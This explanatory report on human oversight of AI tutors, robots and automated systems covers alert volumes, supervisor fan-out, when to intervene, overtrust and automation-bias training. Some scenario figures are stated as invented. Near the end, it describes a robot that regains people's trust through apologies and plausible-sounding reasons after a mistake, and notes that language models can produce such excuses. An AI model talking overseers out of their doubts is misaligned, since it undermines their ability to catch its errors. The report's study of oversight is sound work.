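*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools 2026* (2026) quotes statutory guidance that obliges schools and colleges in England to have appropriate filters and monitoring and to review regularly how well they work. Under the same guidance, they should avoid "over blocking" that unreasonably restricts what children can learn online. A school therefore can't deal with missed alerts by flagging or blocking everything.

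### What 155 alerts a week contain

Suppose pupils at a school have 3,000 conversations a week with an AI tutor, and 6 of them give real cause for concern, such as a mention of abuse. The vendor's detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

In an average week, the detector flags 5.4 of the 6 real cases. It also flags 5% of the other 2,994 conversations, which is about 150. The school therefore gets about 155 alerts, of which about 5 (3.5%) are real. As with the shop cameras that flagged mostly honest customers, most alerts are false because real cases are rare, not because the detector is especially bad.

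If the safeguarding lead spends five minutes on each alert, she needs 13 hours a week, and she reads about 28 harmless chats for every real case. The detector still misses 0.6 real cases a week, or about 23 in a 38-week school year.

The school could add a second filter that checks each flagged chat before anyone sees it. Suppose this filter lets through 90% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones. Or the vendor could raise the detector's threshold, so that it flags a chat only on stronger evidence. Suppose it then catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other chats. These rates are invented, but the trade-off they illustrate is common.

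| Set-up | Alerts a week | Share that are real | Time to read them | Real cases missed in a school year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 155 | 3.5% | 13 hours | 23 |
| With a second filter | 20 | 25% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 43 |
| With a higher threshold | 34 | 12% | 2 hours 50 minutes | 68 |

Both changes save at least ten hours a week, but the second filter nearly doubles the number of missed children and the higher threshold triples it. The second filter may also do worse than the table shows. The calculation assumes that the two filters' errors are independent, but a similar model reading the same words will probably misclassify many of the same chats.

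A school could use the second filter to sort alerts instead of discarding them. Each week, the 20 most worrying alerts would go to the safeguarding lead at once, and someone would read the other 135 by the end of the day they arrived. Only about one in 250 of those would be real, so at five minutes each, the school would spend 11 hours a week to find one more child roughly every two weeks. Many schools would spend that time on a possible suicide risk, but they shouldn't spend it on swearing.

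Reducing the time spent on each alert may be the better option. If each alert shows the sentence that triggered it and the few lines around it, the lead might dismiss most false ones in a minute. All 155 would take a little over two and a half hours, and the detector would miss no more cases than before. She might dismiss a real case by reading too quickly, so the school should check some of the alerts she closes.

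### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and power stations had this problem long before schools did, because adding an alarm to a computerized control system costs almost nothing. The best-known guide is Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from four industry groups. EEMUA recommended an average of no more than 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and a peak of no more than 10 in ten minutes. The groups averaged between 900 and 2,000 alarms a day, with peaks of 180 to 350 in ten minutes.

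*Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system vendor Emerson, gives somewhat looser example targets. Each operator should get fewer than 288 alarms a day, and the plant should act if an operator gets more than 432 or if the ten most frequent alarms make up more than 20% of the total. Fixing the most frequent alerts could save a school a lot of work. If a history class sets off the detector every time it discusses a massacre, one adjustment might remove dozens of alerts.

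If all 155 weekly alerts arrive during a 32-hour school week, the safeguarding lead gets one about every 12 minutes. That is close to the limit for an operator whose whole job is to watch the plant, although the weekly total looks comfortable by EEMUA's count. She also has other work, and reading a chat takes longer than checking a pressure gauge.

The plants' definition of an alarm is at least as useful as their limits. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on EEMUA's guide and the American standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a signal that requires no action should not be an alarm. The vendor of an AI tutor can apply this test by writing down what the teacher should do when she sees each kind of alert. "Pupil has been stuck for ten minutes" passes because she can walk over to help, but "Model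 confidence below 60%" fails unless the vendor can add an instruction.

Plants also rank their alarms. ABB, another supplier, says EEMUA's guide recommends giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. If half of a school's alerts are red, the color is little help in deciding which to open first.

### How many sessions one person can cover

An alert brings the supervisor to one session. A robotics measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once, can help estimate how many sessions she can look after. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) calculate an upper limit on fan-out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The limit depends on how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and how long a person needs to bring it back up.

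Fan-out = (unattended running time ÷ attention time per session) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots she can attend to while one runs alone, and adding 1 counts that robot too.

Suppose two of the teacher's thirty pupils are away, so she has 28 sessions to cover. The AI tutor can work with a pupil for 8 minutes before it needs her, and each visit takes her 1 minute. Her fan-out is 8 ÷ 1 + 1 = 9. She can give nine pupils a minute each and get back to the first just as that session needs her again. If she tries to go round all 28, each pupil waits 27 minutes between visits, and for the last 19 minutes the tutor's help is below the standard she set.

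### What the formula leaves out

Even nine sessions is optimistic, because it leaves the teacher no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% would limit the teacher to six sessions, assuming she is doing nothing else.

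The formula also assumes that sessions need help one after another. If they need it at random times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the other eight will start waiting during a one-minute visit. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of single robots that ten of them would occupy one operator for only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts occur at once or how long robots wait. In classrooms, requests probably overlap more than they would at random, because many pupils reach the hard question together.

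Sessions also wait when the supervisor hasn't noticed that they need her. Cummings and Mitchell add this delay and queueing time to the attention time in the formula. If the teacher's pupils wait an average of one minute for her, her fan-out drops from 9 to 8 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 5. In their simulation of one operator with several military drones, accounting for delays cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems were the main cause. When the drones were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the predicted capacity still fell by 36%.

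Attention time tends to grow with the number of sessions. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. With more robots, choosing takes longer and recalling is harder.

Supervisors also step in before they need to. Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run unaided and found that people left them alone for less time than that. People saw trouble coming and redirected the robots early, or didn't trust them to get around small obstacles. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common earlier formulas both overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once. Teams also fell further below their potential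 when there was a larger gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability. A behavior description from the vendor could help close that gap.

Few people seem to run many AI sessions at once. Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three at a time, and most worked with two to four. They were experienced programmers watching software they understood. They also had to review finished code, which takes longer than glancing at a pupil's chat, so the comparison with a classroom is rough.

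### Closing the gap

By the simple formula, the teacher could cover 28 sessions if the tutor ran well for 27 minutes at a time, or if each visit took her 18 seconds. Neither is likely, but several smaller changes can add up.

The vendor can lengthen the running time by fixing the failures that most often need a teacher. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots each. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving at once when the robots stopped at any obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots planned their own way around obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. A teacher can get a similar effect by having the tutor give practice on material the class has mostly mastered.

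A better display shortens the time a supervisor spends on each check. When Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that people had to scroll, the average number of route-planning robots one person could manage fell from 5.1 to 4.0. If a teacher has to read a whole chat to find out where a pupil is stuck, a two-line summary at the top of the screen could save her most of that time.

The school can also change the lesson. If pupils work in pairs, 28 sessions become 14. If half the pairs work on paper while the others use the tutor, the teacher has seven sessions to supervise at a time. When a dozen pupils make the same mistake, she can pause the class and explain it once at the board, though the formula counts this as twelve visits. A view that groups pupils by problem may therefore help her more than a list of names.

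A second adult more than doubles the available attention if the two divide the work. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a similar division among a fleet manager who watches all the vehicles, a remote operator who helps one at a time, and a field operator who goes to the vehicle if remote help fails. It cites an argument that one person can't watch the fleet and support a single vehicle at the same time, because each task requires a full understanding of the situation. A teacher helping one pupil similarly loses track of the other 27 unless an assistant is watching the dashboard.

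In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote help for automated vehicles at road works, participants could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But these participants were alert, and a teacher supervising an AI at the end of the week may be tired.

The AI can also be more careful about when it asks for help. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled several AI agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. An agent can ask, search for the answer itself, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and it can withdraw its question if it finds the answer. Across 864 simulated cases, coordinating the agents' questions reduced the total penalty, including delays and interruptions, by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The order in which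 the person answers the questions also matters, and ranking each agent's question separately doesn't produce the best order. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, and the cases had only three or four tasks. Still, an AI tutor could similarly give a stuck pupil another exercise while they wait for help, and remove the alert if the pupil works out the answer.

### Letting moderators decide where the AI may act

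A forum moderator can't review every post, however good the display is. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested an arrangement in which people choose keywords in advance to determine where an AI may act alone. The AI could report a comment for action only if the comment contained one of the keywords and the AI classified it as abusive.

The researchers recruited 240 online workers, most of whom knew little about AI or moderation. Participants searched comments for a word, looked at how the AI had classified the results, and kept the word as a rule if they trusted what they saw. Each had to write at least ten rules. For comparison, some participants had no AI and wrote keyword rules that reported every comment containing the word, as many Reddit moderators already do. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled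 the AI's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which did not.

On both sites, the rules raised the AI's precision, the share of reported comments that really were abusive. On Wikipedia, they also worked better than plain keyword rules. One of the most productive rules there was the word "you", because the AI was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary remark, which no keyword list could do.

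On Reddit, the AI was much weaker, and people who delegated to it did no better than those who wrote plain keyword rules. Even at a strict threshold, only 58% of the comments it flagged were abusive. Showing participants which words the AI relied on most helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit it also seemed to lead them to write worse ones, such as a rule matching a common swear word that people there often use in friendly posts. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of the AI in a real Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

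The experiment shows that non-experts can find areas where an AI is reliable, if the AI is already reasonably good. How much abuse such rules would miss is less clear, because the researchers didn't measure the share of all abusive comments that the rules caught. Keywords are also a crude way to describe a situation. Current language models could probably apply a rule such as "hide advertising from new accounts, but send me insults between long-standing members", though a moderator should test it on old posts before relying on it.

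Similar limits could apply to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend "bounded autonomy", in which the deployer specifies what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgment. The supermarket's scheduling software, for example, might be allowed to swap two shifts when both employees have agreed, but not to cut anyone's hours. Their position paper doesn't test the idea.

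### Approving every output or reviewing exceptions

Approving every output soon becomes unmanageable. If the 3,000 tutor conversations contain ten AI messages each and a person spends ten seconds per message, approving them takes the school 83 hours a week. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting rubber-stamping "approval fatigue."

Checking everything can also be a poor use of an expert's time. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used what they knew, such as looking for undeserved points where the AI seemed weak, or focusing on borderline grades.

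Review by exception avoids most of that work, but the supervisor then depends on whatever selects the exceptions. A school can check the selection by reading a random sample of chats that raised no alert. A weekly sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one chat with a fault that affects one in ten, such as a tutor that keeps questioning pupils who have finished. The sample would almost never include a missed child-protection case, because only about one unflagged chat in 4,700 contains one. To find more of those cases, the school needs a better detector and other ways for pupils to ask for help.

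Requiring a supervisor to approve each output makes most sense where outputs are few, mistakes are hard to undo and the decision can wait. A benefits official should open the file for each refusal before approving it. Reviewing only exceptions suits the forum, where posts arrive constantly and the moderator can restore a removed post within the hour.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two methods for the many tasks that fall in between. In batch review, the AI finishes a piece of work and then shows all its changes together. Automated pre-checks handle whatever needs no judgment. The supermarket's software could confirm that next week's schedule gives nobody overlapping shifts or illegal hours, then show the floor manager the dozen changes from last week on one screen. He could probably check those properly in ten minutes, and he would notice that the two employees who can't work together are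 both on the Saturday shift.

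## When to step in: evidence from people supervising robots

A floor manager can take ten minutes to review next week's schedule because nothing happens until he approves it. He has less time when a machine is already running and seems to be going wrong. If he steps in at once, he may interrupt a machine that would have recovered on its own, but if he waits, someone may get hurt. Researchers have often studied this decision with robots, partly because they can show every participant the same failure and time the response.

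### What early and late interventions cost

Suppose a cleaning robot stops in a supermarket aisle. The manager can walk over now, or he can wait another minute and go only if it is still stuck. Waiting is the better choice when:

chance that it recovers × cost of stepping in > chance that it does not × harm from the extra minute

Suppose the manager needs four minutes to walk over and restart the robot, and each minute the aisle is blocked delays customers by one minute in total. In the vendor's records, 80 of 100 such stops clear within a minute and another 2 clear during the next minute. At first, waiting a minute saves the manager an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 minutes and delays customers by an average of 0.2 minutes, so he should wait. If the robot is still stuck after that minute, it has a 2 in 20 chance of freeing itself in the next one. Waiting again would save him an average of 0.4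 minutes and delay customers by an average of 0.9, so he should go.

The answer changes if the harm can't be undone. Suppose the robot is rolling toward a small child and has a 99% chance of stopping by itself. If the manager counts an injury as 100,000 minutes of his time, waiting saves him about 4 minutes on average, but the 1% chance of injury equals an expected loss of 1,000 minutes, so he should stop the robot.

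Many harms are reversible only for a while. A pupil who has used a wrong method once needs a minute's correction, but after a week of practice she may need a whole lesson. Supervisors who wait to step in should therefore do so before the harm becomes hard to undo.

The manager can't learn the chance of recovery by watching one robot for a few days, so that figure belongs in the vendor's briefing.

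### Novices supervising a tunnel robot

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They recruited staff and doctoral students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations, eleven had moderate experience, and five had a lot.

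Each participant watched four recorded runs and could step in once per run by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. In three runs, the robot eventually got stuck. In the other, it went back through a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. The simulation ended when the participant stepped in, and the researchers later resumed it to see how much more ground the robot covered.

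Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on simple cues, such as the robot stopping, being close to a wall or revisiting an area. More experienced people gave the robot time to recover and stepped in closer to the actual failure, which the researchers defined as being stuck at a set point for ten seconds. Earlier in each run, the robot had also recovered from delays by itself, so a pause was a poor sign that it needed help.

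The robot covered significantly more area than it did alone after intermediate or experienced participants intervened, but not after novices did. Timing may explain only part of this, because novices also gave worse directions. Experts pointed the robot away from the trouble, while in one run both novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel. Participants chose the timing and direction together, so the study can't show which mattered more.

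In the run where the robot ignored the new tunnel, it did better alone than with human help. It moved normally until it made its mistake late in the run. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake, and the rest had presumably stepped in over something harmless.

Novices did not seem to know that they were doing badly. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 people answered this question, but the result is a reason not to let new supervisors decide how long to wait.

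Nearly everyone was willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred it to ask. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as especially strong among novices, although the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Requests for help would have been useful when the robot was stuck against a wall, but not for the ignored tunnel, because a robot can't report a mistake it hasn't detected.

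The study is small, and the published statistics make its results look more certain than they are. The analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, and to compare them with a single unaided run per tunnel. The researchers grouped participants afterwards, using participants' own accounts of their experience. Participants could intervene only once per run, so they could not correct a bad intervention, whereas a real supervisor usually could.

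Other work supports the view that a stall is a better reason to look than to take over. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot that was being trained. They too tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

AI supervisors make similar mistakes. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervised a robot and rescued 37 of the 85 tasks that the robot had failed alone. But it also failed 11 tasks that the robot could do alone, after intervening in each one. In one, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

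### Following a robot that has just failed

People may also fail to step in even when they have good reason to doubt the machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this by staging a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants followed a guide robot during the fire, although half had just seen it perform badly.

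In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, those people had seen the robot lead them into the wrong room and circle twice on the way to a conference room. When the smoke came, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most still didn't leave the way they had come.

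Wagner et al. (2018) report in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* that, in total, 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had failed, and 13 of 13 did so when the robot had not failed.

The same group had expected the opposite, based on their online experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let people choose whether a robot should guide them through a virtual maze, then let them choose again for a second maze. After the robot failed once, about half stopped using it when the task was a simulated emergency, and 30% did when only a small bonus was at stake. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, the same three researchers simulated an office evacuation. 71% of people followed a robot that had earlier taken them straight to a meeting room, but only 24% followed one that had taken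 a detour.

To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. They also considered that participants felt safe, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people shift responsibility to the machine, which is almost the opposite of the explanation that they felt safe.

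Wagner et al. also suggest that people in the staged fire may not have realized they had a choice, since many never noticed the exit sign and looked almost only at the robot. In the online studies the choice was clear, because one asked people whether they wanted the robot and the other told them in writing that they could take any path. None of these experiments tested whether this explains the difference in behavior. Still, this explanation is more useful for designing oversight, because a deployer can easily make the choice clear by having the software display "Continue or stop?" when something goes wrong.

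Later studies replicate only part of the result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off an unannounced smoke alarm in an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. But the robot made no mistake beforehand, according to the procedure they describe in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), so the work confirms that people follow robots in a staged emergency, but not that they do so after watching one fail.

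The effect of a single mistake also varies between virtual studies. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes one in which 75% of people followed a robot that had made no mistake and 60% followed a robot that had made one. When people also saw a crowd running the other way, these figures fell to 45% and under 12%. The crowd apparently influenced people more than the robot's earlier mistake did.

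These participants could ignore the robot but couldn't stop or correct it as a supervisor could, so the experiments are closer to a test of commission errors, in which people follow a machine's bad advice. They still suggest that a deployer shouldn't count on staff to remember an earlier failure when they are under pressure. In the staged fire, only an error during the emergency itself discouraged people from following the robot. If a robot fails in the morning, the manager should take it out of service then rather than rely on staff to distrust it in the afternoon.

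### One button for "something is wrong"

A supervisor who sees a robot fail may not know why. Terashima, Yano and colleagues tested a control that doesn't require her to know in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026). Their robot took orders and fetched items in a simulated restaurant. If it did something wrong, users could press a single button on a tablet. A language model then used the order and the robot's previous steps to work out what had failed and make a new plan.

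The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks (55%) when users had no button to correct it, and 43 of 50 (86%) when they did. Users' average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale with the button, although over 90% of them never pressed it. Terashima and colleagues think that just having a way to correct the robot reassured people.

The button can't explain the whole improvement. Eight tasks succeeded because of it, and another 35 of the 50 (70%) succeeded without it, compared with 55% in the first condition. Different people took part in each condition, and the rest of the gain may be due to chance.

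Fifteen tasks went wrong in the second condition, and users pressed the button eight times. All eight presses seem to have led to a recovery, which would mean nobody pressed it in the seven tasks that failed. Some users hadn't noticed anything was wrong. Others, especially younger children, tended not to press even when the robot had failed. Younger children also found it harder to tell what the robot would do next. These users were watching closely at an event, so staff with other work to do would probably catch fewer failures.

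Robinette and colleagues had the same difficulty when they chose robot failures for their maze. They dropped four kinds because pilot participants took too long to realize the robot had failed, or never realized it. One robot kept driving into a wall near the exit, and people didn't understand it was stuck. Another searched everywhere except the right place, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. A robot that keeps moving looks as if it is working, so supervisors also need a time limit for the whole task.

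The tunnel novices had to decide where the robot should go, and often chose badly, while the restaurant users only had to press a button to report that something was wrong. The tasks were very different, but a novice's first action should probably be one that doesn't require diagnosing the problem.

### Intervention rules for novices

A rule for a new supervisor needs a trigger that anyone can see, a waiting time, a first action and a fallback in case that action doesn't work. In one set of recordings in *Body and Soul*, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts after the AI supervisor intervened.

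The two rules below are for the supermarket's cleaning robot, and the details are fictional.

| | The robot blocks an aisle | The robot may injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the harm be undone?** | Yes. Customers lose a little time. | No. |
| **Trigger** | It has stopped in an aisle, and nobody is standing in its way. | It touches a person, a cart or a shelf, or someone has to jump out of its way. |
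| **Waiting time** | One minute | None |
| **First action** | Press "Recheck" on the robot, which makes it plan its route again. | Press the red stop button, and keep people away. |
| **If that does not work** | After another minute, switch it off, push it to the wall and call the helpline. | Clear the aisle and call the store director. |
| **Restart** | You may restart it yourself. | Only the store director may restart it. |

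The one-minute wait in the earlier example comes from the vendor's recovery figures. If the store's records show that the robot usually frees itself after 90 seconds, the manager should lengthen the wait. He should also check whether pressing "Recheck" helps, since it may interrupt a recovery already under way.

Under the injury rule, staff have to act on a warning sign, because the harm happens too fast for them to react to. A robot moving at one meter per second reaches a person two meters away in two seconds, so it has to brake by itself. Staff can still notice that it has bumped a cart and stop it before it comes near a child. They will sometimes stop a robot that is working properly, and someone will then have to mop the floor by hand for the afternoon, which is acceptable.

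A deployer can test a trigger for stepping in by showing two employees the same video and asking whether the trigger has occurred. They will probably disagree about "the robot seems confused" but should agree about "the robot has touched a cart." Staff also have to rehearse the rules.

Fixed rules leave out some of what experienced people know. The experts in the tunnel study did better by judging when to act, so a supervisor who has watched the robot for months could reasonably wait longer when it blocks an aisle. She should not wait longer than the injury rule allows, and even a novice should be free to act sooner than either rule requires if someone is in danger.

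### What may not carry over to chat systems

A supervisor can easily see that a robot has stalled, but a teacher can't easily tell an AI tutor's wrong explanations from its right ones. The closest case in the robot studies is the ignored tunnel, where the robot kept moving and few people noticed the mistake. The teacher therefore has to rely mostly on her pupils for signs that she should step in. For example, if two of them show her the same wrong last line, she can pause that topic for the whole class.

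Waiting also achieves less with a tutor than with a robot, because a robot stuck against a wall may back out by itself, whereas a pupil who has learned a wrong method from the tutor will probably go on using it. A waiting period makes sense when the problem is pace, for example when a pupil has made no progress for five minutes but may still work out the answer. When the content is wrong, the teacher should step in as soon as she is fairly sure of the error.

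A "something is wrong" button is also riskier with a tutor than in the restaurant. The restaurant's customers knew what they had ordered, so they could tell whether the second attempt was right. The tutor might respond by replacing a correct explanation with a wrong one, and the pupil who pressed the button may be the person least able to tell, so the teacher should check the new answer herself.

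Chat systems can also talk people out of their doubts. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, an apology right after the detour made no significant difference. But when the robot apologized, promised to do better or displayed "This exit is closer" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as a robot that had made no mistake. Its exit was about as far away as the nearest marked one, and Robinette and colleagues found that people didn't check. A language model can produce an apology or a plausible reason whenever someone challenges it. The teacher's rule should therefore be not to count an apology from the tutor as a repair, and to keep checking until it gets a similar question right.

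In the robot studies, each person mostly had one machine to watch. A teacher with more sessions than she can supervise at once (her fan-out) will miss many triggers, however clear they are, so the software has to detect them where it can. It can't detect a wrong line in an exercise book.

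## Training people to notice and correct failures

A teacher may know exactly what to do when an AI tutor gives a wrong explanation, yet fail to notice the mistake. In the best-known review of research on this problem, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it.

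One kind of training helped considerably in a series of Berlin experiments that Manzey also worked on. The trainees practiced with a system that failed, instead of only hearing that it might. A school may therefore have reason to pay for this kind of training, even though the previous finding, taken literally, suggests otherwise.

### Practice with missed alarms

The Berlin experiments simulated a spacecraft's life-support plant, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself until a part fails, such as a leaking valve. An automated assistant then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. The person in charge can check the assistant against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears ten seconds later. She must also write down one reading every minute and respond to a symbol that pops up at random. Checking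 therefore takes effort and competes with other work, as it does in a classroom.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for ignoring the procedure. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practiced with the assistant for an hour. The researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the assistant worked perfectly throughout. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults.

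Everyone then ran the plant for 100 minutes. The assistant handled nine faults correctly before it failed.

| Failure in the test | Warned only | Warned, and practiced with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for the 10th fault | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| No alarm for the 13th fault | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | About three quarters accepted it | About three quarters accepted it |

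The groups were small. The percentages for the 10th fault match 8 out of 10 people in one group and 2 out of 11 in the other, though a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had practiced with missed alarms also checked the plant more often when everything seemed fine, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others.

By the 13th fault, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. Supervisors will therefore learn from the first failure they miss even without training, but in a school that failure will affect a pupil.

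The result for the wrong diagnosis is the most important one for course design. Practice with missed alarms had made the students watch the plant more closely, but no more careful about what the assistant told them. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees practiced with wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the plant more closely when there was no alarm.

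Supervisors therefore need separate practice at catching omission errors and commission errors. A forum moderator who has practiced on posts that the filter wrongly hid may be no better at looking for abuse that it let through. A benefits official who has learned to question high risk scores may still miss a claim that the software should have flagged but didn't.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

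Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) tested practice with wrong diagnoses on a larger group of 88 engineering students. The researchers told all the students that the assistant was highly but not perfectly reliable, and to check every diagnosis before confirming it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The assistant then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

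Of the 44 students who had not seen the assistant fail before, 9 (20.4%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, although with only 11 mistakes in total the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers also asked some of the students several times how far they trusted the assistant. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Students did not check less as their trust returned. Those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't, and this difference lasted until the end. A school that judged its course by asking teachers how much they trust the tutor could therefore wrongly conclude that the effect had worn off. The longest sessions lasted about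 two hours, so the study can't show whether the habit would last a school term.

Students could also tell when they had followed bad advice, because the plant's alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. A teacher supervising an AI tutor gets no such sign. If she misses a staged failure in training and nobody points it out, the exercise may only teach her to trust the tutor.

### Looking without noticing

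Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened every reading before accepting the diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation at that point and asked what the students had seen. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly, including three who said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the assistant and followed its diagnosis anyway.

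*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern. Of 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues think the students who missed it kept up the checks they had learned but stopped paying attention to the results.

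This is a problem for any course whose main message is "always check", because a teacher can open a chat, scroll to the end and close it without noticing that the last line is wrong. Trainers could ask her to work out the last line herself before reading the tutor's version, or to say what she expects to find in a pupil's exercise book before opening it. The Berlin experiments tested neither technique, but both would make it obvious to her if she wasn't really reading.

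### How far this answers the pessimists

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that training cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with that, since some people with the right practice still missed the silent fault or accepted the wrong diagnosis. But in both experiments, practice cut the share who made the mistake by more than three quarters. Deployers therefore have good reason to try training if they want far fewer failures to slip through, though it won't eliminate them.

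The experiments support the review more strongly on instructions. Most of the students who received only a warning missed the first silent fault. Every participant was warned, so the experiments can't show whether the warning helped, but it was not enough. The crew of the second 737 MAX to crash were in a similar position, since the flight manual by then described the failure they faced.

All of this evidence comes from one laboratory and from engineering students who worked for a few hours on a plant where a wrong diagnosis always contradicted the readings. They had spent several hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before they used the assistant, so they knew how to check its work. A mathematics teacher has similar knowledge of fractions, but a floor manager has no such knowledge for checking a scheduling algorithm. Practice will help him only with failures he can recognize from what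 he knows about his shop and staff.

### Which training methods work

General research on workplace training can help in deciding how to run the practice. Most of it reports Cohen's *d*, which, like Hedges' *g*, measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. For comparison, *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found average effects of 0.63 on what people learned and 0.62 on how they behaved at work.

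An influential 2006 review by Burke and colleagues, summarized in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, sorted safety training methods by how much the trainee had to do. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, feedback and interactive computer courses came in between, and hands-on practice was the most engaging. The most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging. More engaging training taught people more and did more to reduce accidents and illness, but the results for how safely people worked were mixed.

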